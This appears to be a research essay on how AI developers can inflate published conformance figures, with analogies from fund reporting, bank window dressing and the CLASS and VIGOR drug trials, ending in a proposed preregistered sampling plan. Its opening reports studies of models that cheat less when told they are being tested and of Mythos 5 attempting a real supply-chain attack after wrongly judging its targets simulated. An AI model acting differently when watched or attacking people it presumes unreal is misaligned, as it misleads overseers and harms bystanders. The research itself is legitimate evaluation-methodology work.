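Anthropic has tried to look beyond the written reasoning with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. Reviewers used them on transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge model scored how far awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This score is closer to a measure of behaviour than a label is, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation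 awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. That objection seems right, since suspicion could lead a model to refuse a harmful request or to take a risk because the victims seem imaginary.

### When a model behaves differently in tests

One way to measure the effect is to change what a model believes about its situation while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind. The task was a honeypot, which gave the model an obvious chance to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs by default, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from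 57% to 53%.

If not cheating counts as conformance, the same model would score 93% with the notice and 66% without it. The result is very tentative by peralice's own account. It comes from one added line in one artificial environment and took only a couple of days to produce. Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 also cheated less, averaging about 10% compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But peralice had the impression from other evidence that the two models lie and exploit weak graders to a similar extent. If so, the honeypots made Fable 5.2, the newer model, look more honest than it was.

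OpenAI has found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. In the formula, *m* could therefore be lower than *u*, and a test would then understate how well the model conforms in real use.

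Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective shifted success rates substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect objective shifted them in the other. So beliefs about a test's purpose can change its result, though they may not explain the whole gap. This may also explain in part why the honeypot experiment came out differently, since its added line mentioned agent behaviour and so revealed part of the objective. The difference could equally come from the models or the tasks.

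A model's mistaken beliefs about a test can also affect people outside it. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against real people who had no part in the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

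Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning suggests that it thought the situation was simulated. A practical reason to do so is that a model might also mistake real use for a test. Based on how often GPT-5.2 labelled real traffic as test-like in OpenAI's figures, this might happen in about 54,000 of every million real conversations.

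## Chosen periods in financial reporting

Investment funds and banks have long published figures that depend on the choice of period or date, often with a lot of money at stake. Economists have measured how much that choice can make the figures look better, and regulators have written rules to limit this. Some of those rules would work for conformance figures with little change.

### Funds that open after a good start

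A fund company can start several small funds with its own money, run them privately for a while and then open only some of them to the public, a practice the industry calls incubation. Suppose a company starts ten funds whose managers have no skill, so that each fund's yearly return differs from the market's only by chance, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If the company opens the three funds with the best first year, their first-year returns will be 10.7 points above the market's on average, but their expected lead in the following year is zero.

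Real funds show the same reversal. Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that funds in incubation outperformed other funds by 3.5% after adjustment for risk, and that they attracted more money once they opened. The outperformance then disappeared. Luck may not fully explain this. According to the law article *Star Creation*, some companies also subsidise their private funds and stop when the public can invest.

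Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, confirmed that the average incubated fund did better, by up to 3.41% a year, but found that fund companies also released many funds that had underperformed. Those funds tended to have objectives that attract large inflows, so a company could earn fees from them without a good record.

Evans also found that leaving out all returns from before a fund had a ticker symbol removed the bias, while leaving out small funds did not. A fund gets its ticker at roughly the time the public can first follow it. For a conformance figure, the equivalent date is the day a developer commits to publishing. A developer may reasonably try out several graders and sampling rules in private before then, but it should keep those results out of the published series.

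### Returns added after the fact

Hedge funds do not have to publish their returns. Many managers report them voluntarily to commercial databases, mainly as marketing, and tend to start after a period of good returns. The database then adds the fund's earlier returns, which creates backfill bias. Survivorship bias arises if a database deletes funds that have closed, often after poor results. The main databases have kept closed funds since 1994, which largely solves this problem.

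Backfill has been harder to remove. Jorion and Schwarz (2017), in *The Fix is In*, combined two large databases and found an average return of 10.26% a year, which fell to 5.89% when they counted only returns from after each fund's listing date. More than two fifths of the apparent return therefore came from histories that managers supplied after they knew the results. Some of those early returns may be fair evidence, since outside investors could have held the fund before it was listed. But after adjustment for risk, funds beat others of the same style by 0.79% a month before listing and trailed them by 0.11% a month afterwards.

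Many researchers had tried to correct for backfill by cutting the first year or two from every fund's record. In TASS, one of the two databases, this removed less than a third of the bias.

| Returns counted in TASS | Average annual return |
|---|---|
| All | 10.16% |
| All but each fund's first 12 months | 9.11% |
| All but each fund's first 24 months | 8.82% |
| All but each fund's first 36 months | 8.76% |
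| Only those after the listing date | 5.66% |

Cutting a fixed number of months from the start of each fund's record fails to remove the bias because backfill periods vary so much. The median was 16 months, but about one fund in ten had more than six years of backfilled returns. The bias also distorted comparisons between young and old funds, because more of a young fund's record is backfilled. Young funds seemed to beat old ones by about 1% a quarter in the TASS database, but most of that gap disappeared when Jorion and Schwarz used listing dates to remove backfilled returns.

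Backfill can also change a year's record long after the year has ended. In the 2006 edition of TASS, 6% of the returns for 2005 were backfilled. Ten years later, the share for 2005 across the two databases was 41%, because funds that joined in the meantime had added their past returns.

This kind of bias can arise without anyone choosing a flattering record. The hedge fund database TASS merged with another database around 2000. In *Hidden Survivorship in Hedge Fund Returns*, Aggarwal and Jorion (2010) found that 60% of the funds added between April 1999 and November 2001 were probably included only because they were still operating in March 1999. The resulting bias averaged more than 5% a year.

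An AI developer could produce backfill bias by launching a public dashboard after a good quarter and filling in the previous year, or by adding each new product with its history once the product does well. The developer can address this with little work by marking on the chart the date when each series became public and reporting the average since that date separately. It should also keep dated copies of the old charts so readers can see whether past figures have changed.

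### Balance sheets on reporting dates

A bank that reports its balance sheet only at the end of each quarter has a reason to shrink it for those few days. This practice is known as window dressing. Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in September 2008, did this with a transaction it called Repo 105. In an ordinary repo, or repurchase agreement, a bank hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back soon. Accountants treat this as a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet. Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash, booked the deal as a sale and used the cash to pay off other debts, so its assets and debts both fell. A few days into the new quarter, it borrowed money and bought the securities back.

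Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that the bank had moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet in this way at the end of the second quarter of 2008. Lehman reported net leverage, the ratio of its adjusted assets to its equity, of 12.1, but without Repo 105 the ratio would have been 13.9. Investors could not have worked this out from the accounts, because Lehman did not disclose the practice.

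Banks can also temporarily shrink their balance sheets through ordinary transactions. *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015) used confidential daily data to show that non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from one part of the American repo market at the end of every quarter, about a tenth of that market. Many of those banks reported their leverage as of the last day of the quarter, while American banks had to use averages.

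Averaging works because a bank can't keep its exposure low throughout the year without taking on less exposure. Suppose a bank has an exposure of 100 on ordinary days and cuts it to 80 for the last two days of a period. The reported figure then depends on how often the bank does this and which days count.

| When the bank cuts its exposure | Year-end value | Average of quarter-ends | Average of month-ends | Average of all days |
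|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the year | 80 | 95 | 98.3 | 99.9 |
| At the end of every quarter | 80 | 80 | 93.3 | 99.6 |
| At the end of every month | 80 | 80 | 80 | 98.7 |

Averaging month-end figures helps only until the bank starts cutting its exposure at the end of each month. Such brief cuts barely change an average of daily figures.

International regulators have moved towards using averages to assess the largest banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, scores these banks by their importance to the financial system, and a higher score can mean that a bank must hold more capital. The scores have relied heavily on year-end values. The committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) describes evidence that banks temporarily lower those values, a practice known as window dressing. Because banks are scored relative to one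 another, window dressing by one bank also raises the scores of banks that don't do it.

FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that the Committee's research attributed only about half of the observed year-end contractions to window dressing. Three industry bodies, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that they did not consider the evidence robust, though they supported the aim of better data over the whole year.

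In its 2024 proposal, the Committee favoured daily averages. It acknowledged that some assets are hard to value every day, but warned that exempting them could shift window dressing towards the exempt assets. The Committee published its final amendments in October 2026, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026). In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposed in March to replace certain year-end values with annual averages of daily or monthly values. On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the Federal Reserve expected to complete its new capital rules shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

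The Federal Reserve also wants to make the steps in its capital requirement smaller. The extra capital a bank must hold now generally jumps by half a percentage point or more when its score enters a new band, so a bank just above a boundary gains a lot from lowering its score slightly for a short time. A public target of 98% conformance could tempt a developer at 97.9% in the same way.

Daily averages would suit conformance figures well. To report one, a bank has to pay to value its whole balance sheet every day, but a developer can spread the same grading budget over more days. Grading about 143 random conversations a day costs roughly as much as grading 1,000 every Monday, and it prevents staff from improving the figure by taking special care on Mondays.

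### Backtests and the number of strategies tried

Investors often test a trading strategy on past prices before they risk money on it. This test is called a backtest, and a computer can run thousands in an afternoon. If a researcher tries many strategies and reports only the best, its result may be due entirely to luck, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, worked out how quickly this happens. They used the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's average return above a safe investment by the standard deviation of its returns. For a strategy with no merit, the true ratio is zero, but the ratio measured over *y* years misses it with a standard error of about 1/√y. If a researcher tries *N* independent strategies, the best one will therefore have an expected ratio of

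m_N / √y

where m_N is the same expected maximum as in the calculation for the best of several weeks. With five years of data and 45 worthless strategies, this is 2.21 / √5, or about 1, which many investors would consider good. Bailey and colleagues accordingly advise against trying more than 45 configurations on five years of data. Someone who tried 1,000 would need more than ten years of data to keep the expected ratio of the best one down to 1.

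Readers can adjust for this only if they know how many strategies the researcher tried. A single worthless strategy has about a 1.3% chance of reaching a ratio of 1 over five years, but the chance that at least one of 45 does so is 44%. A backtest with that ratio is therefore fairly strong evidence if it was the only one run and almost none if it was picked from 45, though the two could look identical. Many strategies are slight variants of each other, so the number of independent attempts is often smaller than the number of backtests, but a researcher who reports every attempt at least lets readers account for that.

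The same reasoning gives a minimum sample size for a conformance figure. If a developer can choose the best of *k* weeks, the number of conversations it must grade each week to keep the expected gain from luck below *d* is

n = p(1 − p) × (mₖ / d)²

If an assistant's true rate is 97% and a developer can choose the best of 12 weeks, each week's sample needs about 12,400 conversations to keep the expected inflation to a quarter of a percentage point. The same calculation applies to choosing among graders or definitions, although differences between sets of grading instructions may be systematic and larger than luck would produce. A developer that tried five sets of instructions and published the figure from one should say so.

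### Prescribed periods and complete records

American investment advisers have less freedom to choose their time periods. Since November 2022, they have had to comply with the marketing rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which bars them from choosing results or time periods in a way that is not "fair and balanced". An advertisement that gives a portfolio's performance must also show its results over one, five and ten years with equal prominence, and these periods must end no earlier than the last calendar year-end. If the portfolio is younger than one of these periods, the adviser must use its whole life instead. Private funds are exempt from the required periods.

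Suppose a portfolio lost 5% a year for four years and then gained 30%. Its one-year return is 30%, but its five-year return is only 1.2% a year. The adviser can still advertise the good year, but must show the five-year return with it.

The SEC brought its first case under the rule in August 2023, against Titan Global Capital Management. It found that Titan had advertised an "annualized" return of 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy without making clear that the figure assumed the strategy's performance in its first three weeks would continue for a whole year. A gain of 21% in three weeks, compounded for a year, would produce roughly that figure. Titan agreed to pay more than $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

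The rule also limits extracted performance, meaning the results of only some of a portfolio's investments. An adviser may show these only if it also provides, or offers to promptly provide, the results of the whole portfolio. In March 2025 the SEC's staff made it easier to show an extract without deducting fees, provided the adviser labels it as gross of fees and shows the whole portfolio's results, before and after fees, at least as prominently. Those results must also cover the extract's entire period.

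This applies almost word for word to AI conformance figures. In the earlier example with three traffic segments, a developer could advertise 99.5% conformance in short chats if it put beside it the 98.75% for all traffic, measured over a period at least as long. A reader would then see that conformance is lower in other kinds of use.

Another provision lets an adviser leave similar portfolios out of its advertised results if this does not make the results materially higher or change the prescribed periods. A developer could apply the same test to cases it excludes from its denominator, though it would have to grade a sample of them first. Backtests fall under the rule's stricter conditions for hypothetical performance. Advisers must explain the criteria and assumptions behind them, but the rule does not expressly require advisers to disclose how many strategies they tried, so it does not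 fully address the problem that Bailey and colleagues describe.

The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, maintains the voluntary Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS). A firm that adopts them must place every fee-paying account that it manages at its own discretion in at least one composite, a group of accounts with a similar strategy, and report the results of the whole composite. Closed accounts stay in the composite's history. If four equal accounts returned 12%, 9%, 3% and −4%, the composite's return for that period is 5%, and it stays 5% even if the client who lost money later leaves. Dropping that account would raise the average to 8%.

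GIPS also requires firms to present at least five years of results at first, or results for the composite's whole life if it is younger, and to build up to ten years. Firms may not annualise results for periods shorter than a year or apply a new composite definition retroactively. For an AI developer, a retired model is the equivalent of a closed account. OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's default model several times since 2025, so a figure that begins with the current model may cover only a few months. A one-year figure for ChatGPT as a product would include the retired models, and a separate figure for the current model would show users what to expect now. A ten-year figure would be pointless, but figures for a month, a quarter and a year would be workable.

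### Where conformance lacks an agreed unit

These rules work partly because people agree on what a return is. A portfolio that goes from $100 to $105, with no money added or withdrawn, has returned 5% before fees, and anyone with the prices can confirm it. Conformance has no agreed measure, because graders can disagree widely about the same answers and the figure also depends on whether the developer counts messages or conversations.

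Level 3 assets, in accounting, have no observable market price, so their owners value them with models. Fixed reporting dates do little to protect investors if the owner can choose a model that produces high valuations. Similarly, a developer who can choose a lenient grader can inflate conformance figures even when the evaluation window is fixed. A prescribed period for these figures would therefore also need a stated grader and rule version.

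AI conformance figures are also harder to check against records than investment returns are. Advisers must keep documents that support the performance they advertise, and an outside custodian usually holds their clients' assets, so an examiner can compare the adviser's documents with the custodian's records. GIPS firms can also hire an independent verifier, though the standards do not require it. Usually only the developer or its business customers hold the conversations with an AI system, and they may have promised to delete them. An outsider could check that a published average matches the weekly figures, but could not check the weekly figures without access to the conversations and the grades.

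Deletion matters most when the grader changes. If the new grader catches violations that the old one missed, an unchanged assistant will appear to get worse on the day of the switch. A developer can correct the older figures by regrading a random sample of earlier conversations, but if it has deleted them all, it can only start a new series and explain why.

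## Cut-off dates and time points in clinical trials

Researchers normally write a protocol before a clinical trial begins, stating what they will count and for how long. This leaves them less freedom than an AI developer has when publishing a conformance figure. Even so, two journal articles published in 2000, each on a large trial of an arthritis drug, left out known events that occurred after a chosen point in time.

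Four terms come up in both cases. An endpoint is the event or measurement that a trial compares between groups, such as a heart attack. Follow-up is how long researchers track each patient, usually counted from the first dose. A cut-off date is the last day whose events enter an analysis. An interim analysis is a look at the results while the trial is still running, often by an independent board that can stop the trial if patients are coming to harm.

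Both trials tested COX-2 inhibitors, then a new class of painkiller. Older anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers, some of which bleed or perforate. Manufacturers designed the new drugs to relieve pain without blocking COX-1, an enzyme that helps protect the stomach lining.

### Six months of results from a longer trial

In the Celecoxib Long-term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS), 7,968 patients received either celecoxib (Celebrex) or one of two older drugs, ibuprofen and diclofenac. The main endpoint was ulcer complications (bleeding, perforation or obstruction). Silverstein, Faich and colleagues (2000) reported results for the first six months of treatment in *Gastrointestinal Toxicity With Celecoxib vs Nonsteroidal Anti-inflammatory Drugs*. There were 11 complications on celecoxib and 20 on the older drugs, in groups of almost equal size. If the drugs were equally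 safe, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time (p = 0.09), so the result did not meet the conventional 5% threshold for significance.

Silverstein and colleagues also gave a broader count that included ulcers with symptoms but no complications, with totals of 30 and 49 (p = 0.02). They concluded that celecoxib was associated with fewer ulcers and complications combined.

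Many patients had taken the drugs for longer than six months. Follow-up lasted up to 15 months in the ibuprofen comparison and 12 in the diclofenac comparison. The manufacturer sent results for the entire study to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in June 2000, three months before the article appeared. Witter (2000), an FDA medical officer's report in *Medical Officer Review*, gives the complications and treatment time for both the first six months and the entire study. Subtracting the six-month figures from the totals allows the later rates to be calculated per patient-year (one patient treated for one year).

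| Period | Complications on celecoxib | Per 100 patient-years | Complications on older drugs | Per 100 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 11 | 0.76 | 20 | 1.45 |
| After six months | 6 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Entire study | 17 | 0.73 | 21 | 0.95 |

The complication rate on celecoxib hardly changed, while the rate on the older drugs fell by more than 90%. Over the entire study, the p-value for the difference was 0.45. With only 38 complications, the trial could not rule out a benefit from celecoxib over the older drugs, but it gave little evidence of one. *Older people should NOT be prescribed ‘coxibs’ in place of conventional NSAIDs* (Jüni and Dieppe, 2004) puts the 12-month risk on celecoxib at 1.10 times the risk on diclofenac, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 2.58.

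The period was only one of the choices that affected the result. Witter lists p-values for two endpoints, each for all patients and for those not taking aspirin, which can itself cause ulcers.

| Endpoint | Patients | p-value, first six months | p-value, entire study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcer complications | All | 0.092 | 0.450 |
| Ulcer complications | Not taking aspirin | 0.037 | 0.185 |
| Complications and symptomatic ulcers | All | 0.023 | 0.040 |
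| Complications and symptomatic ulcers | Not taking aspirin | 0.017 | 0.020 |

All four p-values are lower at six months than over the entire study. But for all patients, significance depended on the endpoint. The difference was significant in both periods for the combined endpoint and in neither for ulcer complications alone. *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?* (Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe, 2002) reports that the protocol allowed a claim of difference only if celecoxib did significantly better on ulcer complications than the older drugs together and than each one separately. Celecoxib did not meet that condition in either period.

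### The case for stopping at six months

In its *CLASS Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2001), the manufacturer G.D. Searle gave the FDA two reasons for analysing the first six months separately. The first was that six months was long enough to matter to patients and matched the length of the only comparable published trial. The second was that patients prone to ulcers were dropping out. If a drug upsets someone's stomach, that person may stop taking it before an ulcer bleeds. The patients who remain are less prone to ulcers, so the drug appears to become safer over time. The document adds that the trial's oversight committees had seen new complications almost cease and had unanimously recommended ending the study.

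Some evidence supports this argument. If the risk on the older drugs had stayed constant, the probability of so few of their 21 complications falling in the later period would have been less than 1 in 1,000. Patients with moderate or severe stomach symptoms also had about four times as many complications as other patients, so losing them could well have lowered the later rate.

But the pattern of dropouts fits the argument poorly. Jüni and colleagues point out that withdrawals rose gradually, without a jump at six months, and that the differences between the groups stayed roughly constant. According to Witter, 7.5% of patients on ibuprofen withdrew because of moderate or severe stomach symptoms, the same share as on celecoxib. Yet the ibuprofen group had no complications after six months. Of all the patients who withdrew because of side effects during the study, 82% did so in the first six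 months, so most of these withdrawals had already happened by the end of the published period.

The manufacturer also estimated how many complications the patients who left with stomach symptoms would have had if they had stayed. Including this estimate raised the totals for the entire study to 25 on celecoxib and 44 on the older drugs. The estimate depends on assumptions about what would have happened to those patients, but it shows that the dropout problem did not require a shorter period. The article could have given the results for the entire study with and without the adjustment and explained why they differed.

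The later results also mattered medically, because COX-2 helps ulcers heal and the FDA was concerned that blocking it could lead to more complications in the long term. A six-month analysis can easily miss harm that builds up slowly. Silverstein and colleagues themselves noted that patients with arthritis take these drugs for much longer than six months.

The correction reached fewer people than the original article. The Washington Post reported on the missing data in August 2001, and the journal published two critical letters that November. By then the article was widely known, and buyers ordered about 30,000 reprints. Jüni and colleagues found that most of the 58 doctors at an osteoarthritis workshop in December 2001 had not realised that the published results were seriously biased.

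### Two cut-off dates in one trial

The second trial, VIGOR, compared rofecoxib, sold by Merck as Vioxx, with an older drug, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib reduced the risk of serious stomach events, the trial's main endpoint, by 54%, but patients taking it had more heart attacks. The article, which appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, included heart attacks only up to February 10 of that year but stomach events up to a later date.

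Three patients had heart attacks after the earlier date, and all three were taking rofecoxib. Five years later the journal's editors published *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), a formal warning about the article. The warning gives the figures with and without the three heart attacks.

| Patients | Heart attacks counted | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
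|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | In the article | 17 | 4 | 4.25 | 1.39 to 17.37 |
| All | With the three added | 20 | 4 | 5.00 | 1.68 to 20.13 |
| Without a medical need for aspirin | In the article | 9 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.63 to 10.02 |
| Without a medical need for aspirin | With the three added | 12 | 4 | 3.00 | 0.91 to 12.78 |

The three events change the overall ratio only modestly. The extra time added about 383 patient-years on rofecoxib. There were 17 heart attacks in 2,315 patient-years before the cut-off, and at that rate one would expect 2.8 more in the extra time. The later weeks were therefore about as dangerous as the earlier ones, and leaving out the three events did not hide a sudden worsening.

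The omission mattered more for the explanation of the results. All three patients were in the group with no medical need for aspirin to prevent heart attacks. The article had concluded that the two groups differed in their risk of heart attack, which Curfman and colleagues called misleading. They also noted that the article described the overall difference as a lower risk on naproxen, when it could equally be described as a higher risk on rofecoxib. Jüni and Dieppe argue that any protective effect of naproxen could not explain a fivefold difference.

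According to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a "pre-specified cut-off date" and therefore did not belong in the primary analysis. The editors' complaint was about what the researchers knew before publication. A memorandum dated July 5, 2000, which came to light in lawsuits over Vioxx, indicated that at least two of the article's authors knew of the three heart attacks at least two weeks before submitting the first of two revisions, and four and a half months before the article was published. On August 2, according to CMAJ's timeline, Merck sent the FDA information that included the three heart attacks.

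Both sides could be right about the facts. A trial needs a fixed cut-off for its primary analysis, because otherwise researchers could stop counting earlier or later depending on the latest events. But researchers can keep to that date and still report later events. They could have added one sentence giving the three later heart attacks and the ratio of 5.00 without changing the planned analysis.

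Such a sentence probably would not have changed the drug's history. The FDA published a review with all 20 heart attacks in February 2001, but Vioxx stayed on the market until September 2004. Merck withdrew it after a later trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients without a history of heart disease, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*.

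### Why a date fixed in advance can still mislead

A cut-off fixed in advance prevents researchers from choosing the date that gives the best result, but a comparison of harms and benefits is still unfair if they have different cut-off dates. In VIGOR, the period for counting stomach events was longer than the period for counting heart attacks, so comparing the number of stomach events avoided with the number of heart attacks caused would have understated the harm.

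Dividing each count by its own patient-years corrects for different cut-off dates if the risks are constant, but not if the harm grows over time. Suppose a new version of an AI assistant prevents 100 violations a month that the old version would have committed. It also wrongly refuses 20 harmless requests in the first month, and the number rises by 20 each month. Over six months, it prevents 600 violations and causes 420 wrongful refusals. If the developer counts refusals for only the first five months, it finds 300. Even the monthly average is too low, at 60 instead of 70, because the missing month had the most refusals.

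A separate cut-off can have a practical reason, since doctors may need weeks to review the records of each suspected heart attack. In that case, the fairest comparison is to use the earlier date for both harms and benefits and report all later events separately.

Readers also need to know when the researchers set the cut-off date and what results they had seen by then. A date set before the final analysis may still come after an interim analysis that showed which way the events were going. Jüni and Dieppe report that VIGOR's safety board saw more cardiovascular events in one group at an interim analysis, and then recommended that experts review such events without knowing which drug each patient took. This does not show that anyone chose February 10 because of the results.

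Different cut-offs are easy to overlook. In the same article, Jüni and Dieppe used the risk ratio of 5.00 that includes all 20 heart attacks, yet described the trial as meticulously reported, in contrast to CLASS.

### Switching endpoints and time points

Outcome switching means presenting a different main endpoint from the one in the protocol. Time-point switching means reporting the same endpoint at a different time. The CLASS article did both. It gave symptomatic ulcers equal standing with complications and limited the results to six months.

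Changing a protocol is not always a problem. The two CLASS protocols had eight amendments or administrative changes, one of which lengthened the study by up to three months to collect enough complications. Witter records that all eight came while every patient's treatment was still hidden, so nobody could have chosen them for their effect on the comparison. Jüni and colleagues, by contrast, describe the changes in the published analysis as post hoc, or made after the fact.

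A late change makes a favourable result by chance more likely, as trying many strategies does in a backtest. If two drugs are equally safe, a single comparison has about a 2.5% chance of significantly favouring the new one. With eight independent comparisons, the chance that at least one does so is 18%. CLASS had eight combinations of endpoint, patients and period, but they were not independent because each full-study result included the six-month data, so the real chance would be lower.

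People investigated these two notorious trials because something looked wrong, so the trials cannot show how common switching is. They do show what is needed to detect switching. The critics of CLASS could compare the article with the protocol and the full results because the FDA had made both available. Without a dated record of the original plan, a switched endpoint looks the same as a planned one. Public trial registries now hold such records for many trials, though registration alone does not force anyone to follow the plan.

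### Counterparts in a conformance figure

| In a clinical trial | In a conformance figure |
|---|---|
| Reporting six months when results for a longer period exist | Reporting a new version's first month when the developer has graded three |
| Adding symptomatic ulcers to ulcer complications | Adding mild violations to a figure originally meant for severe ones |
| Counting heart attacks to an earlier date than stomach events | Counting violations avoided up to June, but wrongful refusals only up to May |
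| Omitting known events that came after the cut-off | Leaving out serious violations found between the end of the window and publication |
| Patients prone to ulcers dropping out | Users with difficult requests leaving the product |

Mild and severe violations need separate figures because the mild ones are usually more numerous and can make up most of the total. Suppose a new version of an assistant reduces mild violations in a sample from 300 to 200 but leaves severe ones at 20. The combined count falls by 31%, although the assistant is no safer on the violations that matter most. A combined figure can be useful, as it was for patients who wanted to avoid any painful ulcer, but it cannot support a claim about severe violations.

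Users who drop out can improve an assistant's figures, just as customers who give up on agent tasks can. A developer could check for this by following everyone who was using the assistant on a given day and reporting how many left and how often they had encountered violations before leaving.

AI conformance figures usually lack the control group that a clinical trial has. The VIGOR trial randomly assigned patients to rofecoxib or naproxen and followed both groups over the same months, so a change in medical care or in the seasons would have affected both. If an assistant's violation rate falls from 3% to 2% after an update, the update may have worked, or users may have started asking easier questions.

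A developer can create a control group by temporarily leaving a random share of users on the old version. If the control group's violation rate also falls, from 3% to 2.2%, the update accounts for only 0.2 points of the one-point improvement, provided that the samples are large enough to measure so small a difference. If the old version is dangerous, an ethical developer would not keep users on it just to get a more reliable figure. Doctors face the same problem in clinical trials, which is one reason independent boards carry out interim analyses.

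The other difference is that a trial ends. CLASS had a last patient visit, so critics could ask for the results of the entire study and know what that meant. Patients also stayed on the same drug at the same dose. A deployed assistant has no set end date, and its developer may change the model, the safeguards or the spec in the middle of a window. The closest equivalent to a completed trial is the life of one model version, from release to retirement. When developers retire a version, they could publish a figure for its whole period of use, along with the dates of any changes to its safeguards.

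## Sampling plans published in advance

Developers can publish a sampling plan, which, like a clinical trial protocol, is a dated public statement of what they will sample, grade and report. They have to publish it before the data exist, because anyone who sees the grades can work out the conformance figure. Clinical researchers can sometimes safely change an endpoint halfway through a trial, because nobody analysing the results knows yet which patients took which drug, but conformance figures have no such blinding.

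### A plan for the running example

The sampling plan could fit on one page for the assistant with 100,000 conversations a week. Of these, 90% are short chats, 8% are long conversations and 2% are agent tasks, and the developer can grade 1,000 of the 100,000.

| Clause | What the plan says | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All conversations, in every product and language, with a list of any traffic the developer may not read and its share of the total | Counting only short chats, which raises the figure from 98.75% to 99.5% |
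| Unit | One conversation, which fails if any reply in it breaks a rule | Switching to replies, which can turn 97% into 99.7% |
| Calendar | Every week from Monday, January 4, 2027, plus a rolling 12-week figure | Picking the best of 12 weeks, which adds 0.88 points on average |
| Sample size | 400 short chats, 400 long conversations and 200 agent tasks, spread over all seven days | Stopping when the total looks good, or taking special care on known days |
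| Weights | Each segment's share of that week's traffic, with a second figure that always uses 90%, 8% and 2% | Mistaking a change in traffic for a change in behaviour |
| Random draw | A published program picks the conversations, using a public lottery result from after the week has ended | Redrawing until a sample reaches 98% |
| Exclusions | Sampled conversations without a grade stay in the denominator, and the report gives the figure if all of them pass and if all of them fail | Losing difficult cases without a trace |
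| Grader and rule | One named grader version with fixed instructions, and the spec in force on the day of the conversation | Trying several graders and publishing the most lenient |
| Model updates | The count continues through every update, with the date marked and a separate figure for each version | Restarting the count after a repair |
| Publication | A report ten days after each week ends, whatever the result | Shelving a bad period, as Facebook did with its first-quarter report |

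Using a lottery result to select the sample prevents the developer from choosing a favorable one and staff from knowing in advance which conversations will be graded. A developer that can grade only some weeks should publish each week's chance of being selected but keep the selected dates unknown.

With this sample, the weekly figure has a standard error of about 0.33 points and the 12-week figure has one of about 0.1. The developer can therefore publish every week without asking readers to give much weight to any single week's figure.

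The choice of week probably matters for real assistants. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of unwanted behaviour in ChatGPT and found that, for a typical behaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks, which may explain part of the variation. Even so, a developer that could choose its weeks could often make a new model look better or worse than the old one.

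### Heart trials before and after registration

Some evidence from medicine suggests that trials find fewer benefits when researchers register their plans in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers had preregistered all 25 of the trials published from 2000 onward, but none of the 30 earlier ones. The treatment significantly improved the main outcome in 17 of the earlier trials (57%) and 2 of the later ones (8%).

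Registration could cause such a drop by preventing researchers from choosing the main outcome after seeing the results. Seven of the 30 earlier articles did not identify a main outcome. Among the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If those researchers had been free to present that measure as the main outcome, about half of the registered trials could have looked successful, close to the earlier share.

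The choice of period could also change a result. The Coronary Drug Project, one of the earlier trials, found no reduction in deaths over its original follow-up. Kaplan and Irvin note that a later, unplanned follow-up would have shown a significant benefit from niacin, one of the treatments it tested.

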